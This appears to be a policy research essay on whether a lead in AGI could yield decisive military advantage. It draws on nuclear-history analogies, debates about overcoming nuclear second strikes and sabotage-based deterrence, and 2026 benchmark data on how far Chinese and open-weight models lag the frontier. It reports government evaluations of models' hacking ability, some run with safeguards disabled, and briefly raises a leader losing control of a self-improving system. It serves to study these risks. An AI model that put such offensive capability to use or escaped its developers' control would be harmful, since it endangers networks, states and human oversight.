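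Gordin thinks the spying mattered less than most people assume, and that Soviet scientists would have built a bomb not much later without it. He also thinks that attempts to contain the information failed and that uranium was the only real bottleneck. This suggests that a leader in AI would find it easier to restrict chips than ideas. But Groves's attempt to corner uranium gained only a few years, because the metal turned out to be common.

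### Why the United States did not stop the Soviet bomb

The United States could have attacked the Soviet Union before the Soviets had an atomic bomb, and some people wanted it to. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that the idea reached the top of the American military. In 1947 a board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini recommended that the country prepare to strike first if an enemy was getting ready to attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff sent the report to the White House and marked the passages about striking first for the president's attention.

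Preventive war never became official policy. Gentile says this was because its supporters could not settle what would justify an attack, for example whether Soviet threats to defeat capitalism were enough, and because it offended the American ideal of never striking first. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a report written for the Pentagon, also cites moral aversion to starting a war, and considers it probably the most important reason. It adds that an attack seemed less necessary because the diplomat George Kennan had argued that Stalin would take fewer risks than Hitler.

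Truman's own reluctance to use the bomb is well documented. Wellerstein (2025) describes a meeting in July 1948, during the Berlin blockade, at which the secretary of defense asked for military custody of the bombs. Truman replied that the bomb "isn't a military weapon" because it killed women, children and unarmed people, and two days later he told his cabinet he had refused the request. The account of the July meeting comes from a diary entry written that evening, so it is better evidence than Truman's memoirs, which Gentile thinks project later ideas about deterrence back onto the 1940s. But the diarist headed the civilian agency that wanted to keep the bombs. Truman also had not ruled out using them. That September he told military leaders he prayed he would never have to make the decision, but would make it if necessary.

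It is also doubtful whether an attack would have succeeded. The United States had only 13 warheads in the middle of 1947. According to Gentile, a 1949 military study estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industry. It predicted that the attacks would probably not break the population's will and might unite it against the United States. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe.

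These two explanations have different implications for AGI. If moral scruples protected the Soviet Union, a less scrupulous government might have exploited the same lead. If the bombs were too few and too weak, the monopoly was never a decisive strategic advantage, and Truman never had a chance at world domination. The 1949 estimates favour the second explanation, at least on whether the United States could have won quickly. But the stockpile was growing, and a design tested in 1948 released nearly twice as much energy as the first bomb. If the monopoly had lasted as long as Groves expected, it might have become decisive.

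Groves's forecast could have encouraged delay, because a government that believes it has 20 years before its rival has a bomb sees little reason to start a terrible war now. It may discover its mistake only when the rival tests one. The leader in AI may not know how long its lead will last either.

### Limits of the comparisons

The people arguing about AGI chose most of these cases themselves, and they measured different kinds of success. Ding looks at productivity over decades, while Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner look at who would win a war. A fairer test would list many technological leads of a given length and count how often the leader could have conquered its rivals. None of these works does that. Kokotajlo describes the 2019 essay as an argument by analogy and, at best, one argument among many.

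The bigger problem with these comparisons is that neither electricity nor the atomic bomb could do research. Electrification was slow largely because armies and factories had to wait for people to learn new skills. AGI could do much of the engineers' work itself, including fitting AI into an organisation. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI might therefore be a special case that spreads by replicating itself. If so, training large numbers of engineers, which Ding emphasises, would matter less. AGI would not so easily remove the other obstacle, which is resistance from people like the American naval officers who opposed radio because it weakened their authority.

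The same difference limits the nuclear comparison. Having atomic bombs did not help American scientists invent better weapons faster than Soviet scientists, whereas AGI could speed up research for the leader and, somewhat later, for its rivals. The four years the Soviet Union needed to build its own bomb therefore don't show how long a follower in AI would take to catch up.

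## Whether a lead in AI could overcome nuclear-armed rivals

Since the American nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, no country has been able to attack a major nuclear power without putting its own cities at risk. A country that wanted to dominate the world with AI would have to remove this risk by overcoming its rivals' second-strike capability, their ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack.

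States protect this capability by making some of their weapons very hard to find or destroy. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe the methods in an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The United States spreads its weapons among land-based missiles, submarines and bombers. Britain uses only submarines, while Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks.

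The political scientist James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a secure second-strike capability breaks the old link between wealth and military power. According to Winter-Levy, the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over North Korea, yet they can do little to coerce it on matters it cares about. That gap in total output is larger than the 100-fold gap in income per person that Sytsma looked for in simulations, though North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States.

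Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the weaker side can win if it cares more.

Nuclear deterrence protects a country's survival and other vital interests, but not everything it wants. Fearon accepts that a leader in AI might seize marginal territory from a nuclear power, or defeat a country without nuclear weapons, which most countries lack. A leader that could not overcome its rivals' second strike would fall short of world domination but could still become extremely powerful.

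### Aschenbrenner's claim

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that the advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade, and robot factories building what they design. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers. Millions of tiny drones would slip into enemy territory and sabotage nuclear forces. The factories could also build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

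He thinks a lead of a couple of years would bring complete dominance. If AI improved itself very quickly, a lead of months might be enough, because superhuman hacking alone could perhaps shut down an opponent's armed forces. The claim about years depends mostly on industry, while the one about months depends on software and a few weapons that the leader could build quickly. Evidence for one claim may therefore not support the other.

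Aschenbrenner illustrates the power of superior missile defence with an Iranian attack on Israel, in which the defenders intercepted "99%" of 300 missiles. At that rate, three missiles get through, which is an excellent result against conventional warheads, but three nuclear warheads could destroy three cities. Winter-Levy also warns against comparing the defence of small areas of Israel against small rockets with the defence of the whole United States against a full-scale Russian or Chinese strike.

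### How AI might defeat a second strike

An attacker could try to destroy all of its rival's weapons, intercept the ones that survive, or block the order to retaliate. In their interview with 80,000 Hours, Winter-Levy and Lalwani argue that AI would help with each of these, but that defenders have countermeasures.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Radar is of little use underwater, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, and steer large numbers of underwater drones. The defender could respond with decoys that play recordings of a submarine, or keep its fleet close to home. Between the 1960s and the 1980s the US Navy was sometimes good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow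 straits, but it never came close to being able to destroy them all at once.

AI is better suited to finding mobile launchers. The United States probably collects far more images and signals than its analysts can examine, and software that recognised launchers could greatly shrink the area to search. But a country could counter this cheaply and simply, without advanced AI, by hanging netting over its roads, building dummy launchers or driving the real ones faster.

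Missile defences have to track warheads travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them within about half an hour. Winter-Levy mentions that an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years. The attacker's missiles can also carry decoys, which usually cost less than interceptors. A country that no longer trusted its missiles to get through could deliver nuclear weapons in other ways. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence.

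Hacking is the most plausible way for AI to disrupt command networks, and the hardest for outsiders to assess. Fearon expects states to isolate these networks more thoroughly as the threat grows. He adds that any loss of communications would be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. Some states have prepared for losing contact altogether. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander would open after concluding that an attack had destroyed the country.

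### Fearon's reply

Fearon complains that arguments about AGI and nuclear weapons can turn into a game without rules, because whatever defence he proposes, someone can imagine an AI clever enough to defeat it. He concedes that he does not know what anyone could do if AGI could brainwash a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the five biggest problems.

Fearon therefore looks for limits that would apply even to a superintelligent system. It could not break the laws of physics, predict which plan of attack a general will choose by tossing a coin in private, or reliably forecast events that depend on a vast number of interactions it cannot observe. He also cites the RAND researcher Edward Geist, who argues that combining all the sensor data needed for a perfect first strike may be computationally intractable.

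Fearon's most persuasive point is that nobody can rehearse a first strike against the real target. Such a strike would require thousands of steps to work together, many at the same moment, against forces that the defender is moving and hiding. An attacker can run simulations, but these rely on its existing intelligence about the defender and would repeat any mistake in it, such as taking a decoy for a submarine.

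Even a very effective attack would leave survivors. Suppose, as an illustration, that a defender has 200 warheads and the attacker has a 95% chance of destroying each one. On average, ten survive. If the outcomes are independent, the chances are as follows:

| Chance of destroying each warhead | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than 1 in a billion |
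| 95% | 10 | About 1 in 28,500 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |

The warheads' fates would not be independent, because many warheads share a submarine. If the 200 warheads were on ten submarines and the attacker had a 95% chance of sinking each, it would sink all ten about 60% of the time. The other 40% of the time, at least 20 warheads would survive. The average number of surviving warheads is still ten, but the attacker is now more likely to destroy them all and also has a large chance of a worse disaster.

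Strategists disagree about the value of destroying only part of a rival's nuclear arsenal. Winter-Levy describes an academic view that destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, since the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States. The US government has long followed a different approach, damage limitation, based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. How much damage a country would accept is a political question that better technology cannot settle.

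Fearon makes a good case that no careful government could be confident that a first strike would succeed, but this doesn't show that one would fail. A strike could work even if nobody had good reason to expect it to, and a reckless leader might try one. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

### Months ahead or years ahead

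A leader six months ahead would have little time to build hardware. Satellites, underwater drones and interceptors take years to deploy in large numbers, and rivals would notice many of them before they were ready. The leader's best opportunity would be in software, including better analysis of data it already collects. Winter-Levy points out that rivals might not notice such an improvement, and so would not know they needed to respond.

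Fearon's argument about countermeasures would be much weaker if the leader were years ahead, because a rival can add decoys and submarines only if it has the time and money to keep up. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could make keeping up unaffordable. This depends on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out the other's spending. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, the rival could not overcome the defence by building more missiles.

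This example assumes a larger price drop than Pimpale forecasts. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A $100,000 interceptor would require a hundredfold reduction.

Even a tenfold reduction would require savings in manufacturing as well as office work. The two space-launch companies whose accounts Pimpale uses spend roughly 50 to 70% of their money on research, development and administration, and eliminating all of that would make their products only two to three times cheaper. The rest would have to come from production and components. Pimpale gives one example that suggests large savings are possible there. A device that helps satellites orient themselves can sell for more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

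The leader would not need cheap interceptors for every missile if its first strike destroyed most of them. In the illustration above, a defence that stopped 90% of the ten surviving warheads would let one through on average. A lead of several years therefore also weakens Fearon's point about survivors. It weakens his point about other ways to deliver nuclear weapons less, because missile interceptors cannot stop a torpedo, though better surveillance would help.

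A lead in AI would help least with the problem of rehearsal. A leader could test its interceptors against its own missiles, but it could not practise a simultaneous attack on every real submarine and launcher. Pimpale suggests, however, that an attack might become easier to contemplate. More accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads, which Pimpale estimates would reduce the death toll from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo that has restrained leaders since Truman.

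*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* also concludes that nuclear weapons would give a lagging state only some extra time, because states without a comparable AI base could not strengthen their forces fast enough and would eventually lose their power. This is plausible for a country that stays far behind, but much less so for one that reaches the leader's present level within months, because it could then use AI of that level to design countermeasures.

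The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) make a similar point about AI capability in general in *Against racing to AGI*. Progress may be continuous enough that no single level of AI gives its owner a decisive advantage over anyone one level below, though people who favour racing seem to imagine such a level. An owner of level-30 AI might be able to dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals at level 29.

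A small lead in AI today is poor evidence of a decisive advantage without some further reason to think the lead will grow. The usual objection is that an intelligence explosion would quickly turn a small gap into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that rivals could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres before the gap grew too wide. They add that very rapid self-improvement would make the leader more likely to lose control of its own system, in which case no country would have the advantage. They do not regard these points as conclusive, and better security could stop both theft and sabotage.

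### Beliefs and preventive attack

A state that is behind in AI may attack before it learns whether Fearon is right. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, examines preventive attacks, in which a state tries to stop a rival's progress before the rival becomes too strong. Possible targets include data centres, chip factories, power supplies and researchers. Leaders act on what they believe about AGI, so a government could bomb data centres to prevent a perfect first strike even if such a strike was never possible.

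A government's fear of losing its ability to retaliate against a nuclear strike can make the world more dangerous even if nobody attacks. That government might build more warheads, move its launchers faster or let lower-ranking officers decide when to fire. Winter-Levy warns that such measures protect the ability to retaliate but also make accidents more likely.

Mueller is fairly optimistic about preventing open war, because leaders usually avoid risks they can see are large. Covert sabotage is harder to deter. If the victim cannot tell who was responsible, it cannot credibly threaten to retaliate, and an attack with little downside may be worth trying even if it has a small chance of success. But attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. China might not want to attack. Its leaders could let the United States do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results and concentrate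 on using them better.

Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that the assumption used to justify a race to superintelligence is also a reason to avoid one. If superintelligence would let its first owner overcome every other country's nuclear forces, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its survival and have a strong reason to attack before the project was finished. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, gambling that the United States would not respond with nuclear weapons.

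They identify three conditions under which the United States could race without running a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals do not understand what superintelligence could do. But then they are not racing, and the United States has no need to race either.
- It keeps its progress secret. This would be difficult, because rivals can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
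- Its rivals think they have a good chance of winning. The race must then be very close, which leaves no time to slow down for safety.

Racing to build AGI gains the leader little if rivals can steal the technology, and rivals who cannot steal it have more reason to attack.

The argument is strong against anyone who accepts Aschenbrenner's premises, but it does not show that war is likely. Attacking American data centres would itself risk nuclear war, and a government with doubts about superintelligence might prefer to wait. If Fearon is right and governments know it, they have less reason to race or to attack.

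Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back or racing. The same is true in Abraham and colleagues' model when the dangers of acceleration are large.

Katzke and Futerman think the countries could check on each other, because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. Vaynman and Volpe give reason to doubt this, because they say that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors might recognise superintelligence if it came from a separate government programme, but they would have much more trouble if it came from the next version of a commercial assistant.

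Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each country, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2, and holding back while the other races 0. They reduce the value of mutual racing to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a decisive advantage is uncertain. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy.

This is true only in the strict sense. With their adjusted numbers, a country does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but better by racing if its rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Their case against racing therefore depends on their further claims that restraint makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own.

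### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of preventive attack would deter any state from making an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI. They call their scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If a state made such a bid, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary.

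Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the scheme partly by arguing that states would act this way anyway. They do not expect a superpower to stand by while a rival turns its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. They think the right measures could turn the impulse towards sabotage into a more stable system of deterrence.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails on timing. A state with a secure second strike can wait, because it will still be able to retaliate after an attack, but a state that relies on sabotage has to act before its rival finishes, so it must know how close the rival is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* treats this need as a weakness of deterrence by sabotage. A large data centre is easy to see from space, but its exterior does not show whether the computers inside are serving customers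 or training a superintelligent system.

*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* goes further and argues that the scheme has no stable equilibrium (a situation in which no state could do better by changing course alone). It also warns that uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more sympathetic, since a pause enforced by deterrence would give researchers and governments time to reduce other dangers. But they doubt the pause would last. Destroying a data centre would not easily stop researchers from finding better algorithms, which would eventually let them build the same system with smaller and more scattered computers.

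They also worry that if companies become good at stopping hackers and saboteurs, only missile strikes would be left to enforce the scheme. A government that misjudged what was happening in a data centre could then start a war between nuclear powers.

Mueller points out that securing AI projects conflicts with leaving them open to attack to reassure rivals, because much of the security that stops spies from stealing a model also keeps out saboteurs. Deliberate vulnerability would also be hard to arrange in the United States, where many private companies own the data centres and have strong reasons to protect them.

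## How far behind the leaders competitors are

A rival that is months behind the leader in AI is more likely to copy it or prepare a defence in time than one that is years behind. Several organisations have tried to measure the gap, and most of their estimates for 2026 fall between two and ten months. They usually take a competitor's new model, look for an older leading model that did equally well on the same tests, and count the months between the two releases. The estimates therefore depend on the choice of tests and what counts as doing equally well.

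Most of these comparisons are between open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

### Hacking tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. It found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4 Pro from DeepSeek, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models from 4 to 7 months earlier. For most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

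The first part of the test had 70 short tasks, such as finding flaws in software, exploiting websites and breaking encryption. AISI rated 18 of them as suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner and 8 for an expert with at least ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, matched two models from February, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, at every level of difficulty. V4 Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

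In the second part, models attacked a simulated company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. The range of 4 to 7 months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro.

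The open-weight models were much cheaper to use:

| What AISI priced | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One full-length run on the network | Opus 4.5 or 4.6: $85 | GLM-5.2: $46; V4 Pro: $1.19 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.6: $15.17 | GLM-5.2: $6.12 |
| One short task that both models always solved | Opus 4.5: $12.50 | V4 Pro: $0.28 |

At these prices, one Opus run costs as much as 71 runs of V4 Pro. Extra attempts can make up for unreliability, but not for a step the model cannot do at all.

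AISI considers the network results weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks have no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and when a model stalls, it is unclear whether it lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

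Its most important warning is that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models from before April 2026. That month, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen. GLM-5.2's progress does not show how soon an open-weight model would match those two.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a stronger model than GLM-5.2. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They tested it on the same simulated network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model scores points for each stage of turning a flaw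 into a working attack, and at the last stage it can run any code on the target.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on the network, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | Not reported | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

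The American score of 76% appears in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Kimi K3's single complete attack in ten attempts matters more than its average suggests, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 65% of the time. That estimate is very rough because it rests on one success, and defenders of a real network might notice the failed attempts.

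UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with their safeguards switched off, so they compared what the models can do rather than what an ordinary customer can get from them. They call the assessment preliminary, and they estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

Kimi K3 looked much closer to the leaders on general tests. According to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, it trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded in a report that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag no longer applied.

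The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain the contrast. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, so anyone who collected Claude's answers would get plenty of general knowledge and programming but few examples of attacks. This is plausible, but it cannot fully explain the weaknesses of Chinese models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro also fell far behind on unpublished tests of abstract reasoning and of translating code between programming languages, and no safety filter blocks those tasks.

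### General tests

CAISI tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ, each question *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a correct answer is:

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model gets half of the questions right when their difficulty equals its ability. CAISI chose the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results and converted them to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

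CAISI estimated that V4 Pro was about eight months behind, whereas DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. AISI's hacking tests gave other answers for the same model:

| Tester | Tests | Closest older model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI | 70 hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | Simulated network | Worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
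| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

DeepSeek has an interest in reporting a short lag, and CAISI, as an American agency, might prefer a long one. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one of them. Some of the disagreement comes from tests that have become so easy that both models score near the maximum. On one mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On CAISI's unpublished programming test, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

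Public benchmarks tend to make open-weight models look better than they are, because developers can train on the tests or on very similar tasks. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts open-weight models 4 to 6 months behind on public ones but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one on this index. Epoch uses a lenient standard, counting an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If Epoch required the open-weight model to score higher, the lag would be six months. Its researchers think they may understate the gap, because open-weight models do worse on private tests and closed developers do not always release their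 best models.

Analysts who agree on the scores can still calculate different lags. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models. In April 2026, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. That was above the eight-month-old GPT-5 (150.0) but below Google's five-month-old Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), so an analyst could defend a lag of either five or eight months. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each group and measure the distance between the trends, though this can hide a sudden change.

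### Whether the gap is closing

AISI found a shorter lag in 2026 than in 2025. Epoch AI found a lag one month longer than its earlier average, which was three months and about 7 points. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the method, so the two results together do not establish a trend in either direction.

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) see a much clearer trend. They work for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells analysis of the AI industry, and they divide recent history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agents. In their account, one company opens each era with an impressive new kind of model, and others then work out how it did so, copy the important ideas and close the gap. They say the time open-weight developers need to catch up has roughly halved with each era. Those developers took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's o1-preview,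 the first reasoning model. They took 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5 and six to match GPT-5.2, the two models that open the era of agents in this account.

Cloutier and colleagues studied only three eras and chose different models and benchmarks for each. They also measured how long followers took to match the first model of an era, and by then the leaders had released newer ones. When Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5, for example, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Followers could therefore match each breakthrough sooner without getting any closer to the newest model. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their benchmarks.

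### Open or closed, American or Chinese

In Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the lag is the time since a closed model first reached the open-weight model's score on an index designed for comparisons over several years. On 3 December 2026 the leaders were:

| Model | Developer | Weights | Score | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | Closed | 368 | 0 |
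| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot, China | Open | 337 | 93 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | Open | 323 | 177 |

The best American open-weight model was thus about three months behind the best Chinese one. Amazon was not at the frontier despite being American, so the gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5.2 is not necessarily due to Moonshot being Chinese. It may also reflect differences in money and priorities between companies that publish weights and those that do not.

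A country's lead is the gap between its best model and its rival's best model, whether or not their weights are public. Comparing only open-weight models would miss any better Chinese model whose developer kept it private, and Alibaba has kept the weights of some models private, including Qwen3-Max. When an American company publishes a model's weights, it also shortens the Chinese lag, because Chinese developers can download them.

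A leading company's closest competitor can be in another country. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that when Moonshot launched that model in October, it scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, which combines ten sets of tests (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, and the listed models from OpenAI and Google scored 53. Anthropic's closest competitor on that index was therefore a Chinese company that was about to publish its model's weights.

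By 4 December Kimi K3.1 Pro had fallen 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on Artificial Analysis's index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The company changes the tests in this index from time to time, so part of the difference may come from the index and not the models. But any follower looks closest just after its own release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and 29 days later the same model was 93 days behind.

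### Fewer months, more distance

As in Kokotajlo's corrected argument, a shorter lag in months can conceal a larger gap in ability. The gap is roughly the lag multiplied by the speed at which the leader improved during that time. Suppose the leader at first gains 2 points a month on some index and later gains 6:

| Period | Leader's progress | Follower's lag | Gap in ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 2 points a month | 8 months | 16 points |
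| Later | 6 points a month | 5 months | 30 points |

The follower has cut its lag by three months, yet the gap has almost doubled.

Raschka's figures show that similar lags in time can correspond to different gaps in score. Amazon's model is 84 days and 14 points behind Moonshot's, while Moonshot's is 93 days and 31 points behind Anthropic's. The second gap in points is more than twice the first, but the true ratio is uncertain because points at the top of the index may not mean the same as points lower down.

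GLM-5.2 shows that a model can be only months behind the leaders and still perform much worse. In July 2026 AISI placed it 4 to 7 months behind, closer than open-weight models had been in 2025. In the joint test that month, it scored 24% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models scored 76%. Much of that gap comes from the April jumps. AISI and CAISI did not publish the same comparison for 2025, so the scores do not prove that the gap had grown.

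The lag in months matters most to those with time to prepare, such as a bank that wants to repair its software before criminals can download a model as good as today's best. A government that fears an attack next week needs to know how much better the attacker's current model is than its own.

### Why competitors catch up and leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how both can happen at once. In their model, the performance *p* of an AI system depends on the money *i* that a developer spends on computing power for training:

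p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

The function fₕ converts money into computing operations, and fₐ converts operations into performance. Both improve over time, as chips get cheaper and researchers find better algorithms. This has two effects:

- The access effect: a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it.
- The performance effect: a given budget buys better performance, so the largest spenders reach a new level first.

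The access effect can be very strong. Training a model to recognise 93% of the images in a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power available per dollar doubled about every two years, and that better algorithms halved the computation needed for image recognition every nine months. Together these rates cut the cost of a fixed level of performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, a result that cost $1 billion would cost $280 million a year later and $22 million after three years.

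At that pace, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 22 months to reach the leader's present level. Recent followers have been much faster. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computation OpenAI used for GPT-5, though it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's index less than six months later. Algorithms improving at the rate for image recognition would have reduced the computation needed by only about a third in six months. Either algorithms for language models improve much faster, or followers also gain from published methods and the outputs of the leaders' models.

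The leader benefits from the same efficiency gains, and it can widen its advantage by increasing its spending faster than others or keeping its improvements secret. Revenue from a successful model also helps pay for the next one. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annualised revenue since the general release of Claude Code, its programming tool, in May 2025. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed developers may be able to train their models continually on feedback from users. A company that publishes its weights sees little of what people do with the copies they run themselves.

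Pilz and colleagues also argue that a lead matters less when a task has a performance ceiling, because followers eventually reach it. Programs for reading handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from owning the best one. A lead matters more in direct competition, such as financial trading or a lawsuit, where even a slightly better system may take most of the reward. A leader in AGI might therefore lose its advantage in bookkeeping within a year but keep one in hacking, where attackers and defenders compete directly.

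### Distillation

Distillation gives followers some of the benefit of the leaders' spending without the expense. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). It found that Chinese organisations were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways, partly to offset restrictions on chips. Distillation is not illegal, and developers elsewhere do it too.

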